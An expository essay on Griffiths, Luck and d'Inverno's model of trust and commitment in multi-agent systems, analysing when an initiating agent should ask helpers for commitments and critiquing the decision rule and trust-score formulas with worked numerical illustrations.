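# Why trust when a plan is adopted may not predict cooperation when it is carried out

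## Plans, promises of help and trust between agents

A multi-agent system consists of programs or robots, called agents, that share an environment and decide for themselves what to do. An agent often lacks the strength or information to reach a goal alone, so it needs help from another agent with goals of its own. Much early work in the field assumed that agents would do whatever other agents asked. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth discussed this "benevolent agent assumption" and were among the first to argue that it is unrealistic for autonomous agents, whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

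Without the assumption, an agent has to ask for help and may not get it. The agent that has the plan and asks for help is the initiator, and the agent it asks is the helper. The initiator chooses its plan at adoption time and needs the help later, at execution time. It chooses whom to ask partly by trust, which here means its estimate, usually a number from 0 to 1, of how likely another agent is to do what it agreed to do. An initiator that asks early relies at execution time on an estimate it made at adoption time. How safe that is depends on what happens inside the helper between those two times, so a model of the problem has to include the helper's decisions as well as the initiator's.

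Nathan Griffiths, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, computer scientists at three British universities, developed such a model between 2000 and 2003. The longest account is Griffiths's doctoral thesis, *Motivated Cooperation in Autonomous Agents* (2000), which specifies the agents formally and demonstrates them in a small simulated warehouse. Griffiths treated the software as secondary to the theory and ran example scenarios with 30 agents and 30 plans. The model describes how agents built this way would behave, and the simulation shows that the mechanisms run, but neither is evidence about how people, or agents designed differently, keep their promises.

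### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The model starts from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which the philosopher Michael Bratman and his collaborators proposed in the 1980s. An agent's beliefs are whatever it takes to be true of itself and its surroundings, and they can be wrong. Its desires, which Griffiths mostly calls goals, are the situations it would like to bring about, and they may conflict. Its intentions are the plans it has adopted and is disposed to carry out. Griffiths notes that researchers in this tradition generally claim only that these words help people describe and predict a complicated system, not that such a program must really have beliefs or desires.

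Bratman argues that agents need intentions because deliberation uses time and computing power. An agent must at some point settle on something and act, rather than weigh up its desires afresh at every step. Settling also lets it plan further ahead. Someone who intends to be in London tomorrow can arrange a meeting there and rule out an appointment in Glasgow at the same hour. An intention can limit deliberation and support planning only if it resists reconsideration, but an agent that could never give one up would be unable to adapt when the world changed. BDI agents therefore hold intentions that are stable but revocable.

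Unlike an intention, which can stay private, a commitment is a promise one agent makes to another, and the other agent may rely on it when making its own plans.

Each of Griffiths's agents takes its plans from a library of ready-made ones. Each plan lists the goal it achieves, the conditions under which it applies and a sequence of steps. Some steps are actions and others are subgoals, for which the agent finds another plan when it reaches them. Griffiths extended this standard scheme with steps that need several agents. In a joint action, different agents must contribute at the same time.

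In the warehouse example, four agents work in a row of four rooms: a delivery area with a charging point, a standard store, a long-term store and a waste disposal area. Any agent can pick up a small box. Only agent 3 can pick up a large box alone, but any two agents can lift one together by each taking an end.

### Motivations

Beliefs, desires and intentions leave open where an agent's goals come from and why it would take on anyone else's. Griffiths, building on earlier work by Luck and d'Inverno, answers both with a further component. A motivation is a standing drive, such as hunger. The set of motivations an agent has is fixed, but the strength of each one varies with circumstances. Griffiths (2003), in *Supporting Cooperation Through Clans*, a later conference paper, defines a motivation as a tuple $(m, i, l, f_i, f_g, f_m)$, where

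- $m$ is its name, $i$ its current intensity and $l$ a threshold;
- $f_i$ updates the intensity when the agent's beliefs change;
- $f_g$ generates goals once the intensity exceeds the threshold;
- $f_m$, the mitigation function, determines how far achieving a given goal would bring the intensity down again.

Each warehouse agent has three motivations. Tidiness gives the agent the goal of storing a box when it sees one in the delivery area. Vitality sends the agent to recharge when its power is low. Maintenance makes the agent check, when it is idle, that the stored boxes are in the right place and have not expired.

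Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent's motivation to be tidy has an intensity of 2 and a threshold of 3, and that its designer has attached a factor of 2 to the belief that a box is waiting. (Multiplying an intensity by a fixed factor when the agent holds a certain belief is the simplest update rule in the thesis.) When the agent sees a box and updates its beliefs, tidiness doubles to 4. This is over the threshold, so the agent acquires the goal of storing the box, picks a plan from its library and adopts it as an intention. It may already have other intentions. In each reasoning cycle, it selects the intention that would do most for its strongest motivation and performs the next step of that plan. Once the box is stored, the mitigation function lowers tidiness, and the agent looks around again.

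The value of a goal to an agent is the amount by which achieving it would reduce the intensity of the agent's motivations. In Griffiths's version, that amount depends on how intense the motivation is at the time. A meal, for example, is worth a lot to a hungry agent and little to one that has just eaten. So an agent can value storing a box highly at ten o'clock and much less at noon, even though neither the box nor the agent's basic character has changed. Agents value requests from other agents in the same way.

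### From a plan to a shared commitment

Suppose agent 1 notices a large box in the delivery area and forms the goal of storing it. Two plans in its library apply. In one, a single strong agent carries the box, so agent 1 would have to ask agent 3. In the other, two agents each lift one end. Agent 1 scores each plan by combining its cost and risk, and a lower score is better. The less agent 1 trusts the agents able to do the work, the higher the risk. Because a plan may contain subgoals that can be achieved in several ways, it has both a best-case score and an average score.

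In Griffiths's thesis, agent 1 starts out with trust of 0.49 in agent 2, 0.52 in agent 3 and 0.55 in agent 4. Lower plan scores are better. The single-carrier plan scores 13.85 at best and 21.96 on average, while the two-agent lift scores 23.82 on both, so agent 1 prefers to turn to agent 3. Griffiths then cuts agent 1's trust in agent 3 to 0.1. The single-carrier plan now scores 30.0 at best and 38.83 on average, against 33.53 on both for the two-agent lift. Agent 1 chooses the two-agent lift because the rule favours the plan with the larger lead, and the lift's lead of 5.3 on average exceeds the single carrier's lead of 3.53 in the best case. Agent 1's trust in the other agents therefore determines which plan it pursues before it has sent any requests.

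Next it has to decide whom to ask. In *Annotating Cooperative Plans with Trusted Agents* (2003), Griffiths, Luck and d'Inverno describe how the initiator goes through the plan and marks each action with the agent it considers best placed to perform it, normally the most trusted agent with the necessary ability. The initiator distrusts and excludes agents whose trust value is below a minimum, though the minimum is lower when the goal is important enough that trying and failing would be better than not trying. If every capable agent is distrusted, the assignment fails. Agent 1 can take one end of the box itself, and for the other end it picks agent 4, whose trust value is 0.55, assuming its minimum is no higher than that. It could also ask agent 2 as a reserve, but that requires extra messages, and an agent that keeps itself free but isn't needed will tend to trust the initiator less next time.

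Griffiths chose this order of events. In the earlier model he drew on, by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, an agent first gathers a willing group, which then works out a plan. Griffiths's initiator has its plan before it asks anyone, so it can send its requests immediately or wait until the plan reaches the step that needs help.

What the request says matters too. Agent 1 should mention the goal as well as the action, because getting the box stored serves agent 4's motivations, while holding up one end of it probably doesn't. Griffiths and colleagues also give a case where an initiator would do better to leave out the goal. A law-abiding person who enjoys driving might agree to drive, but not to drive the getaway car in a robbery.

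Agent 4 now puts the request through three tests. The first is whether it trusts agent 1, which it does, at 0.96 in the thesis's starting values. The second is whether the request is worth anything to it. The request has value because agent 4 has also seen the delivery area, its tidiness is high at that moment, and storing a box would lower it. The third is whether lifting the box conflicts with anything it already intends to do. Agent 4 has no plan that would keep it at the far end of the building, so it agrees.

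Some of these grounds are more durable than others. An agent's trust in another changes only a little after each piece of joint work, and intentions are designed to be stable. But Agent 4's consent depends partly on the intensity of a motivation, which can change every time the agent observes its surroundings and is the most changeable quantity in its architecture.

While agent 1 is still collecting answers, the arrangement is provisional, and agent 1 has what Griffiths calls a nominal commitment to the agents it has approached. If agent 4 had refused and agent 1 had turned to agent 2 instead, agent 1 would have transferred this commitment from agent 4 to agent 2. The thesis defines a nominal commitment as a commitment to inform the others if one later stops cooperating, not to do the work. If agent 4 were under only this obligation, it could fulfil it by telling the others that it had changed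 its mind.

Once enough agents have accepted, the initiator chooses one agent for each action, and the group forms a stronger commitment called a cooperative intention. It names the goal, the plan and the participating agents, and each participant adopts an individual intention to carry the plan out. The agents need more than a shared goal to cooperate. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, whose theory of joint intention Griffiths adapts, give the example of people who all run for the same tree in a rainstorm. They share a goal but aren't cooperating, and if there is little room under the tree, they are competing. Agents must also agree on the method, since one may lift its end of a table while the other tries to drag it.

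It also contains conventions, which are rules for what a participant must do when it no longer has reason to continue. Wooldridge and Jennings had already required a joint goal to be justified. Griffiths splits that requirement in two: the goal must be relevant, and it must have motivational value for each agent committed to it. When a participant finds that the goal has lost its value, the convention requires it to tell the others, and the cooperative intention then dissolves. So even under the full commitment, agent 4 may legitimately withdraw when its motivation fades.

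If nobody takes it, the agents carry out the plan together. At the joint step, agents 1 and 4 each lift one end of the box at the same time. Their commitments end when the box is in the store or the attempt has failed. Each then raises its trust in the other if they succeeded, or lowers it if they failed.

Griffiths distinguishes two risks: agents may decline to help, and agents that have agreed may still not do their part at execution time. Agent 1 has dealt with the first risk by asking agent 4, which agreed. Its protection against the second is a trust value of 0.55 and a set of conventions that allow agent 4 to withdraw. Some time may pass before the lift, because agent 1 has other intentions and may have to recharge first. Meanwhile, agent 4 keeps updating its beliefs, and its motivations with them. It agreed to help because its tidiness motivation was high when the request arrived,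 so it may not cooperate if that motivation has faded by the time the box must be lifted.

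## The argument that early commitments from distrusted agents cost too much

Agent 1 could avoid some of this risk by not asking agent 4 for help until it is ready to lift the box. Griffiths lets the initiator choose when to obtain the commitments it needs. Under an immediate commitment strategy, it picks helpers, sends requests and forms the cooperative intention as soon as it adopts the plan. Under a delayed commitment strategy, it starts on the plan alone and does all of that when it reaches the step that needs help.

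### The premises and the conclusion

Griffiths starts from the fact that commitments take effort to obtain. They also limit what else an agent can do, because once agent 4 has promised to help with the lift, it can't take a job scheduled for the same time at the other end of the building.

Griffiths also argues that the longer the gap between getting a commitment and relying on it, the more time the helper's motivations have to change. Motivations respond to what an agent perceives, so they are more likely to change in surroundings that change quickly. He concludes that in a dynamic environment it may be better to postpone commitments until execution time.

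His last premise is that trust indicates how likely an agent is to fulfil a commitment. If the other agents are generally distrusted, they are more likely to renege, so getting commitments from them when the plan is adopted may not be worthwhile.

Griffiths and colleagues repeated this argument almost word for word in the 2002 version of their paper on annotating plans. In the 2003 version, they changed "may be too expensive" to "may be considered too expensive", which makes the expense a matter of the initiator's judgement. For lack of space, they didn't explain in either version how an agent should make the choice, so the details have to come from the thesis.

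It isn't clear what "expensive" means here. The initiator does the same work under both strategies, and Griffiths himself argues that it can't tell in advance which will cost less. The total depends on how many agents refuse, which depends on motivations the initiator can't see. Inferring those motivations from the agents' behaviour would take a lot of effort and probably be inaccurate. The initiator can calculate only a minimum cost, from the number of actions that need help. Griffiths therefore advises it to concentrate on the risk that other agents will cause the plan to fail. Since he sets cost aside, he is unlikely to mean that early requests cost more to make.

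The claim makes better sense if it is about how much help the initiator can expect for its effort. Getting a promise from a distrusted agent takes as much effort as getting one from a trusted agent, but the promise is less likely to produce any help. If the helper reneges, the initiator must either spend more effort finding someone else or abandon the plan. On this reading, the initiator should compare the expected gain from asking early with the expected gain from asking late, but Griffiths never makes that comparison in numbers.

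The word "generally" also matters because the initiator chooses a strategy before assigning agents to actions, so it doesn't yet know whose promises it will rely on. Griffiths has it consider its trust in every agent capable of the work, giving more weight to those it trusts most. His claim is therefore about a pool of possible helpers, which may include a dependable agent even if the average is poor.

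### How each strategy fails

An initiator that asks early may get a commitment that the helper later breaks. Agent 4, for example, might break its commitment if its tidiness faded before the lift.

An agent that asks for commitments early may also get a refusal from an agent that would have agreed later. Griffiths mentions two ways this could happen: the other agent's motivations could change so that the request becomes worth something to it, or it could finish whatever job conflicted with the request. If agent 1 asks while agent 4 is on its way to recharge, agent 4 may refuse, and agent 1 may abandon a plan that would have worked two hours later. Changing motivations can threaten early commitments, but they can also lead an agent to accept a request it would have refused earlier, which is a reason to wait that has nothing to do with trust.

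The main danger in waiting is that nobody agrees when the time comes. By then the initiator may have carried out its own part of the plan, and that effort is wasted. The later the joint step comes in the plan, the more work a refusal can waste, from almost nothing if the step is first to nearly all of the initiator's work if it is last.

Waiting is even riskier when a plan needs help several times. In the appendix on his software, Griffiths explains that an initiator using the delayed strategy handles actions one at a time, forming a new cooperative intention for each. The plan for storing a large box contains two joint actions, lifting the ends and putting them down. Taken literally, this means that agent 4 would agree to lift its end, help carry the box into the next room, and then receive a separate request to put it down. As a rough illustration, suppose a plan has three joint steps and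 a 70% chance of finding a helper for each, independently. The initiator would find all the help it needs only about 34% of the time. An initiator that asks early may also fail to fill all three places, but it learns this before doing any work.

Waiting also lets an initiator choose its helper using its latest information, whereas one that asks early has settled on whoever looked best when it adopted the plan. Griffiths doesn't list this among the reasons for waiting, but elsewhere in the thesis he decides against having an agent store the trust values it used to select a plan and reuse them when it picks helpers. The values may be out of date by then, and a longer delay makes that more likely. The agent's beliefs about what others can do may be out of date too, since it might have seen one of them do something new.

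The initiator's circumstances can change too. Griffiths uses the term "plan over-commitment" for cases where an agent selects a detailed plan too soon and its circumstances then make the plan unusable. In his example, an agent next to a box intends to go to another location and to pick up the box. It moves first, and its plan for picking up the box no longer applies because the agent is no longer next to it. Choosing the plan later would reduce this risk. Griffiths still has his agents select plans immediately, partly because it is simpler to ask for help with a particular plan, and he thinks replacing a failed plan takes fairly little effort.

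That may be right for an agent working alone. But if the initiator has already recruited helpers, they have kept themselves free for a plan that nobody will carry out. Like reserves who aren't needed, they will tend to trust the initiator less. An early commitment can therefore be wasted even when the helper is perfectly reliable.

### The decision rule

Griffiths doesn't think any computationally realistic rule for choosing a strategy will give the best result in every domain. When there are few agents, the number that can do the job matters more than how much the initiator trusts them, because the initiator will have to try them anyway unless it distrusts them completely. When the domain changes quickly, the rate of change matters more than trust, partly because trust values may change before the plan is carried out. Even within one domain, agents come and go. So each initiator chooses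 a strategy separately for each plan, using a function that its designer adapts to the setting.

The function uses a risk rating and an estimate of how dynamic the environment is. The initiator calculates the risk rating from its trust in the capable agents, with higher numbers for greater risk. For the second estimate, the agent counts how many of its beliefs have changed on every reasoning cycle and averages these counts over some recent period. A short period makes the estimate react quickly to a burst of activity, which a long period would smooth out.

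The agent could count changes in its own motivations rather than in its beliefs. Griffiths prefers beliefs because an agent that knows nothing about others' motivations has no good reason to assume that they change when its own do. Counting belief changes takes little extra work, since the agent updates its beliefs anyway, but it gives the same weight to a change that would alter agent 4's willingness to lift a box as to one that agent 4 would never notice.

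Each measurement has a threshold. Under Griffiths's rule, an initiator generally waits if the risk is too high or the environment is changing too fast, and otherwise asks at once. He makes asking at once the default because he believes it suits most situations. Most earlier models of cooperation also had agents commit immediately, so he can present his rule as extending them to extreme conditions. He doesn't compare the two strategies to show that asking at once is usually better. The worked example in the appendix follows a single request, made as soon as agent 1 has adopted its plan, and doesn't include a delayed request for comparison.

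When a plan that needs help contains a subgoal, the subplan the agent later picks for it inherits the parent plan's strategy. Griffiths argues that deciding again each time could take too much effort and would probably give the same answer. The second reason is doubtful because, by the time the agent reaches a subgoal, execution is closer, and both its trust in others and the pace of change may be different.

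The rule as Griffiths wrote it has several mistakes. Let $r$ be the plan's rating, $c$ the measured rate of change, and $\theta_r$ and $\theta_c$ their thresholds. In the formal specification, which the appendix repeats, an initiator should delay if and only if

$$r > \theta_r \quad\text{or}\quad c > \theta_c$$

and should not delay if and only if

$$r < \theta_r \quad\text{or}\quad c < \theta_c .$$

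The first mistake is in the accompanying prose, where Griffiths reverses the formula by writing that an agent should delay if the risk estimate is *less* than the risk threshold. The earlier example of storing a large box shows the difference. Agent 1's best-case rating for the plan that relies on agent 3 is 13.85 when its trust in agent 3 is 0.52, and 30.0 when that trust falls to 0.1. If we invent a threshold of 20 and ignore dynamism, agent 1 would use the formula to ask a trusted agent 3 early and a distrusted one late, as the argument requires. If agent 1 followed the prose instead, it would ask early only when it distrusted agent 3.

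Griffiths probably switched between trust and risk, which rises as trust falls. Just before this, he says the threshold marks the point at which there are too few trusted agents, and a test for too little trust should use "less than". The same confusion may have affected his advice on tuning. He suggests raising the thresholds if helpers often break early commitments, and lowering them if initiators that wait often fail to find help. Under the formula, a higher threshold makes delay rarer, so an agent that followed this advice would respond to broken commitments by asking early more often.

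The condition for not delaying contains a separate logical error. The opposite of "the risk is too high or the environment is changing too fast" is "the risk is acceptable *and* the environment is slow enough", but Griffiths again wrote "or". Suppose the rating is 30 against a threshold of 20, and one belief changes per cycle against a threshold of five. Under the specification, the initiator should both delay, because 30 is more than 20, and not delay, because one is less than five. No function can return both answers, so nobody could implement the specification for cases where one measurement is above its threshold and the other is below.

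Griffiths also uses $r$ inconsistently. The text describes it as the risk of trusting others, but the formula uses the plan's overall rating, which combines that risk with other factors such as the plan's length. In the appendix, the plan for storing a small box has a best-case overall rating of 10.05, of which only 2.05 is the risk of cooperation. A plan with dependable helpers could therefore exceed the "risk" threshold just because it was long.

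These problems are easy to fix. The initiator should delay asking if the risk component alone is above its threshold or the rate of change is above its own, and otherwise ask at once. A more serious question is whether low trust belongs in the rule at all.

### Whether distrust is a reason to wait

The argument for waiting when the available helpers are distrusted doesn't follow from the premises as directly as the argument for waiting in a dynamic environment, because an untrustworthy helper might break even a promise it made a minute ago. A small model helps to separate the two arguments. It is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from Griffiths or his colleagues.

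Suppose the finished plan is worth 100 to the initiator. If a helper agrees and then doesn't do its part, the initiator loses 40. Under either strategy, the initiator loses 5 by choosing and asking helpers. The chance that somebody agrees is 90% at adoption time and 70% at execution time, when the initiator has less time to search. If everyone refuses at adoption time, the initiator loses only the 5, because it hasn't started work. If everyone refuses at execution time, it also loses 30, the value of the work it has already done alone.

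Trust, $t$, is the chance that a helper honours a commitment it has just made. For an early commitment, the helper's motivation must also survive the delay. The chance that it survives $d$ days is $s = e^{-hd}$, where $h$ is the daily rate at which motivations lapse. When $h$ is 0.02, a motivation has about a 2% chance of lapsing each day and an even chance of lasting 35 days. The initiator gets help from an early commitment only if the helper is trustworthy and still motivated, which has probability $ts$.

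The expected value of asking early is then

$$0.9\,[100ts - 40(1-ts)] - 5$$

and the expected value of waiting is

$$0.7\,[100t - 40(1-t)] - 0.3 \times 30 - 5 .$$

The square brackets in each formula give the initiator's expected payoff once a helper has agreed, with a gain of 100 if the helper delivers and a loss of 40 if it doesn't. The number in front of the brackets is the chance that a helper agrees. The waiting formula has an extra term for the 30% chance of losing 30 units of work. It has no $s$ because a commitment made at execution time doesn't have to last through a delay.

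With a highly trusted helper ($t = 0.95$) and a ten-day delay at $h = 0.02$, the helper's motivation has an 82% chance of surviving, so the initiator has a 78% chance of getting help once the helper has agreed. Asking early is worth 57.0 and waiting is worth 51.1. If the delay is 20 days, asking early is worth only 39.2, while waiting is still worth 51.1.

| Trust $t$ | Lapse rate $h$ | Early, 5 days ahead | Early, 10 days ahead | Early, 20 days ahead | Waiting | Waiting is better after |
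|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 13.1 days |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 27.4 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 13.4 days |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 9.7 | −7.0 | −25.7 | 16.8 | 3.4 days |

Cutting trust from 0.95 to 0.6 makes both strategies much less valuable but hardly changes which one is better. Waiting becomes better than asking early after 13.1 days with the trusted helper and 13.4 days with the less trusted one. If anything, lower trust here keeps asking early the better strategy for a few hours longer.

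Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of asking early shows why:

$$\text{early} - \text{waiting} = 1 + t\,(126s - 98).$$

Trust multiplies the whole bracket, so it changes the size of the difference between the strategies, but apart from the stray 1, the sign of that difference depends on $s$, the chance that the motivation survives. The bracket becomes negative when $s$ falls below 98/126, or about 78%. This threshold is the chance of finding a willing helper late (0.7) divided by the chance of finding one early (0.9). Asking early gives the initiator better odds of agreement, but waiting becomes the better choice once the risk of fading motivation outweighs that advantage. Waiting doesn't make an unreliable helper more reliable, because the helper is as likely to break a new promise as one made two weeks earlier.

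The gap of a few hours comes from the 1, and its direction depends on the numbers chosen. If the chance of finding help at execution time were 50% instead of 70%, waiting would become better after 28.6 days with the trusted helper and 28.2 days with the less trusted one, so distrust would slightly favour waiting. In both cases the effect is too small to base a strategy on.

The comparison changes if distrusted helpers are also fickle. Suppose the helper with $t = 0.6$ loses its motivation at a rate of 0.08 a day, four times as fast as before. It has an even chance of losing interest within about nine days, and waiting becomes better after only 3.4 days. Distrust is then a good reason to wait, but only because the initiator has taken it as a sign that the helper is fickle. Griffiths's trust value falls when joint work fails, whether the helper was dishonest or merely changed its mind, so the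 initiator can't tell from the number alone which kind of helper it has.

Griffiths's conclusion could also follow from the assumption that a helper that agrees on the spot will do the job. He may have been assuming this, because when he lists how each strategy can fail, he mentions broken commitments only for the immediate strategy, and the main failure he gives for the delayed strategy is that nobody agrees. The assumption is plausible for lifting a box, where the action follows the agreement within seconds. In the model, it would mean that a late commitment always succeeds, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 100 - 9 - 5 = 56$ however low trust is. Asking the helper with $t = 0.6$ early would be worth less than 35 even if motivations never changed, so waiting is better whatever the delay. With the highly trusted helper, asking early is still better for delays of up to 10.5 days.

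Under this assumption, low trust is a reason to wait, even when the helper isn't fickle. The assumption is much less plausible when the task takes the helper a week, or when the initiator has to hand over something valuable before the helper starts. In those cases, a dishonest helper also has plenty of opportunity to renege after a late agreement.

The model can overstate the loss from early commitments. It assumes the initiator loses the full 40 whenever a helper's motivation lapses, but Griffiths's conventions require such a helper to tell the others. With a few days' warning, the initiator might find a replacement and lose much less. The model also fails for very short delays, because adoption and execution then happen at practically the same time and the chances of finding help should be equal.

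The decision rule omits the length of the delay, even though the argument starts from it. In the model, the result depends on the product of $h$ and $d$, the rate of change multiplied by the time available for it. If the motivation of the helper with $t = 0.6$ lapses at 0.08 a day and the initiator needs help in two days, asking early is worth 23.4 and waiting is worth 16.8. If the helper's motivation lapses at 0.02 a day and the initiator needs help in 20 days, asking early is worth 9.7, so waiting is better. The initiator should therefore ask early in the faster-changing environment and wait in the slower one, a result that no threshold on the rate of change alone can produce.

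An initiator may not know how long the delay will be, because it switches between intentions as its motivations change. But a rough estimate, based on the number of steps before the one that needs help, would be better than none.

### Agents the initiator will not ask at all

The argument about distrusted agents is hard to reconcile with the rule that excludes agents below the minimum trust value. Griffiths adopts that rule because assigning no one may be better than depending on agents that will probably renege. The initiator applies the rule whenever it selects helpers, whichever strategy it is using.

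Suppose agent 3 is the only agent that can do a job, and agent 1's trust in it is 0.1, well below the minimum. If agent 1 uses the immediate strategy, it finds out straight away that it has nobody to ask and can look for a different plan. Under the decision rule, however, such low trust may produce a risk rating high enough to make agent 1 delay. It then does its own share of the work before running the same test at the step that needs help. Unless its trust in agent 3 has risen by then, or another capable agent has turned up, it still has nobody to ask and has wasted that effort. So the advice to delay can help only with agents whose trust is above the minimum but not far above it. An initiator would do better to check whether it has anyone it is willing to ask before deciding when to ask them.

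The illustration also supports setting a minimum trust value. When a late commitment can fail, waiting makes a loss on average if $t$ is below about 0.43, and the initiator should then drop the plan unless asking early is worthwhile. Asking early can still be profitable slightly below that level. With a trust value of 0.4, a lapse rate of 0.02 and a delay of five days, asking early is worth 4.6, while waiting loses 2.8. Griffiths's use of a single minimum for both strategies is therefore a simplification.

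The exception for important goals first appeared in a footnote in the thesis. Griffiths and colleagues later built it into the threshold, so that each agent's minimum falls as its current goal becomes more important.

The model supports something close to this. If the finished plan is worth $V$ instead of 100, an initiator that waits breaks even when trust is $60/(V+40)$. The minimum trust needed is therefore 0.43 when the plan is worth 100, 0.25 when it is worth 200, and 0.14 when it is worth 400. If the plan is worth more than 200, the initiator should be willing to ask a helper that will let it down three times out of four. Each failure still loses 40, so the attempt makes sense only because the rare success is worth so much.

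The importance of the goal has little effect on when to ask for a commitment. With trust at 0.6 and a lapse rate of 0.02, waiting becomes better after about 12.8 days for a plan worth 400 and 13.4 days for a plan worth 100.

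## What a trust score measures and what it leaves out

The comparison between asking early and asking late assumed that the initiator knows $t$, the chance that a helper honours a promise it has just made. In practice the initiator has a trust score built from its past dealings. Griffiths treats this score as an indication of whether a helper will keep its commitments, but whether it is depends on how the initiator calculates it and what those dealings were like.

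### Where the number comes from

In *Cooperative Plan Selection Through Trust*, Griffiths and Luck set out the trust value that the later work uses. They drew on Marsh (1994), who had formalized trust in a way that could be built into artificial agents, and on the sociologist Diego Gambetta. Gambetta treated trust as one agent's estimate of the probability that another will perform a particular action, made before the first agent can check. In Griffiths and Luck's version, each agent stores one trust value for every other agent it might work with.

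That single value covers every task, whereas Gambetta's definition was about a particular action. Marsh had also described situational trust, which depends on the situation. In Griffiths and Luck's example, an agent might trust another to extract product information from a database but not to decide which product is the best value for money. They accept that situational trust is the more powerful idea, but leave it out because calculating a value for each task could take too much computation. Griffiths and colleagues similarly decline to score honesty and veracity separately because agents generally can't reason well enough to assess them. These are good reasons to use a simple score, but they aren't evidence of how well it predicts cooperation.

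An optimistic agent starts with high trust in strangers and raises it a lot after a success, while a pessimistic agent starts with low trust and cuts it sharply after a failure. In the simplest version of the rule, each agent has one fixed percentage for raising its current trust after joint work succeeds and another for lowering it after joint work fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that both percentages are 10%. A success then takes trust from 0.55 to 0.605, and a failure takes it to 0.495. A helper that starts at 0.2 and keeps 60 promises out of 100, with the failures spread evenly, ends up at about 0.90. A helper that starts at 0.55 and keeps 50 out of 100 ends up at about 0.33. Over many dealings, trust climbs towards 1 for helpers that keep more than roughly 53% of their promises and sinks towards 0 for those that keep fewer. It doesn't settle at the proportion of promises kept, so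 the initiator can't read it as a probability. Griffiths and Luck describe the numbers as comparative values with no meaning of their own.

Trust changes only after joint work, and the initiator doesn't ask agents whose scores are below its minimum. An agent that drops below the minimum through bad luck may therefore never get a chance to recover, unless it needs the initiator's help itself.

### Turning trust into risk

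Griffiths and Luck define risk as the inverse of trust, $R = 1/T$. Trust of 0.9 gives a risk of about 1.1, trust of 0.5 gives 2, and trust of 0.1 gives 10. If $T$ were a probability and every attempt were independent, $1/T$ would be the average number of attempts needed for one success. That suits a job the initiator can keep retrying, but for a job with one chance, the initiator should care about $1-T$, which would be the chance of failure. Cutting trust from 0.9 to 0.8 or from 0.2 to 0.1 would add ten percentage points to that chance, but the first cut adds about 0.14 to $R$ and the second adds 5.

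Often several agents could do the job. Griffiths and Luck consider using only the most trusted one, but it might refuse. They also consider adding up everyone's trust, but that gives the last resort as much weight as the first choice. They settle on ranking the candidates from most to least trusted and dividing each one's trust by its rank:

$$R_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{T_1}{1} + \dfrac{T_2}{2} + \dots + \dfrac{T_n}{n}}$$

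A plan looks less risky when more agents can perform its actions, because the sum over candidates is in the denominator. This fits Griffiths and Luck's assumption that a plan is more likely to succeed when many agents can do the work. With agent 1's starting values in the warehouse, an action that only agent 4 could perform (trust 0.55) has a risk of 1.82. If agent 3 could do it too (0.52), the risk falls to 1.23, and with agent 2 as well (0.49) it falls to 1.03. This holds in general. A new candidate with trust $T$ pushes any less trusted candidates down a rank, but if there were $n$ candidates before, the denominator still grows by at least $T/(n+1)$.

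The main problem with the risk rating is that extra candidates lower it too easily. Five agents with trust of 0.4 each produce a risk of 1.09, slightly lower than the 1.11 for a single agent with trust of 0.9. If the initiator's minimum is 0.5, it won't ask any of the five, but the formula still includes them because it covers every agent capable of the work. Even if the minimum is lower, having five candidates mainly makes it more likely that one will agree, and that one still has a trust value of only 0.4. The rating therefore mixes the risk that nobody accepts with the risk that a helper accepts and then doesn't deliver. Extra candidates reduce the second risk only if there is time to call on a replacement.

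For a joint action, Griffiths multiplies the trust values of the agents in each possible team, so two agents with trust values of 0.7 each have a combined value of 0.49. Multiplying makes sense if the agents fail independently. But the warehouse agents all have the same three motivations and can see the same deliveries, so whatever distracts one may well distract another.

The risk of the whole plan is the sum of the risks of its steps, which is hard to justify if trust values only show which helper is more trustworthy. Suppose one plan needs a single action from a helper with trust of 0.4, and another needs two actions from a helper with trust of 0.9. Their risks are 2.5 and 2.2, so the initiator prefers the second plan. Taking the square root of each trust value keeps the helpers in the same order but changes the risks to 1.58 and 2.11, so the initiator now prefers the first plan. An initiator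 that knows only the order of the helpers has no basis for choosing between these two scales, and therefore none for choosing between the plans.

### What one number merges

Agent 1's trust in agent 4 falls by the same amount whether agent 4 dropped its end of the box, never meant to come, or meant to come and then lost interest. Agent 1 should respond differently in each case, giving a clumsy helper easier jobs and avoiding a dishonest one. A helper that loses interest may be an excellent choice for a job that starts immediately.

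Incompetence and dishonesty may be hard to tell apart, even for someone who knows what happened. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, notes that agents have finite resources and may over-promise accidentally or deliberately, such as by promising ten parking spaces to twenty cars. A car park operator who miscounted the spaces would have the same record of broken promises as one who lied about them.

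The record also depends on the circumstances in which the helper made and kept its promises. Suppose agent 4 has made agent 1 twenty promises. Eighteen fell due on quiet days, when agent 4 had nothing else to do, and it kept them all. The other two fell due on busy days, and it kept one. Agent 4 has kept 19 out of 20 overall, but if agent 1 now needs help on a busy day, the relevant record is one out of two, which is too little evidence to conclude much.

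Separate records for quiet and busy days would help, but each would contain fewer dealings. Situational trust, as Griffiths and Luck describe it, wouldn't solve the problem either, because it distinguishes between the jobs the initiator wants done, and here the job is the same but the helper's workload has changed.

Records may include too many days when helpers had no competing commitments, because helpers turn down requests that conflict with what they already intend to do. An initiator that asks at the last minute therefore gets promises mostly from helpers that are free at that moment, and it sees how they behave when they are free. An initiator that asks two weeks ahead gets promises from helpers that expect to be free but may be busy when the time comes. If it relies on scores from last-minute requests, it is using them to predict behaviour in circumstances it has hardly ever observed.

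A trust score also depends on how far ahead the initiator has asked for help. In the earlier illustration, a helper honoured 95% of fresh promises, and its motivation had an 82% chance of lasting ten days. An initiator that had only ever asked at the last minute would give this helper a score of about 0.95, while one that had always asked ten days ahead would give it about 0.78. Each score is correct for the delay at which it was measured. If the first initiator used its score for a promise due in ten days, it would be too optimistic. If the second reduced its score again to allow for fading motivation, it would get 0.64 and be too pessimistic. Recording the delay alongside each outcome would let an initiator avoid both mistakes.

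### Counting kept promises

The usual Bayesian estimate fixes one defect of the percentage rule, because it does settle at the proportion of promises a helper keeps. The initiator begins by treating every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After it has seen $k$ promises kept out of $n$, its estimate of the chance that the helper keeps the next one is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

A complete stranger scores one half. A helper that has kept 19 promises out of 20 scores 20/22, or 0.91.

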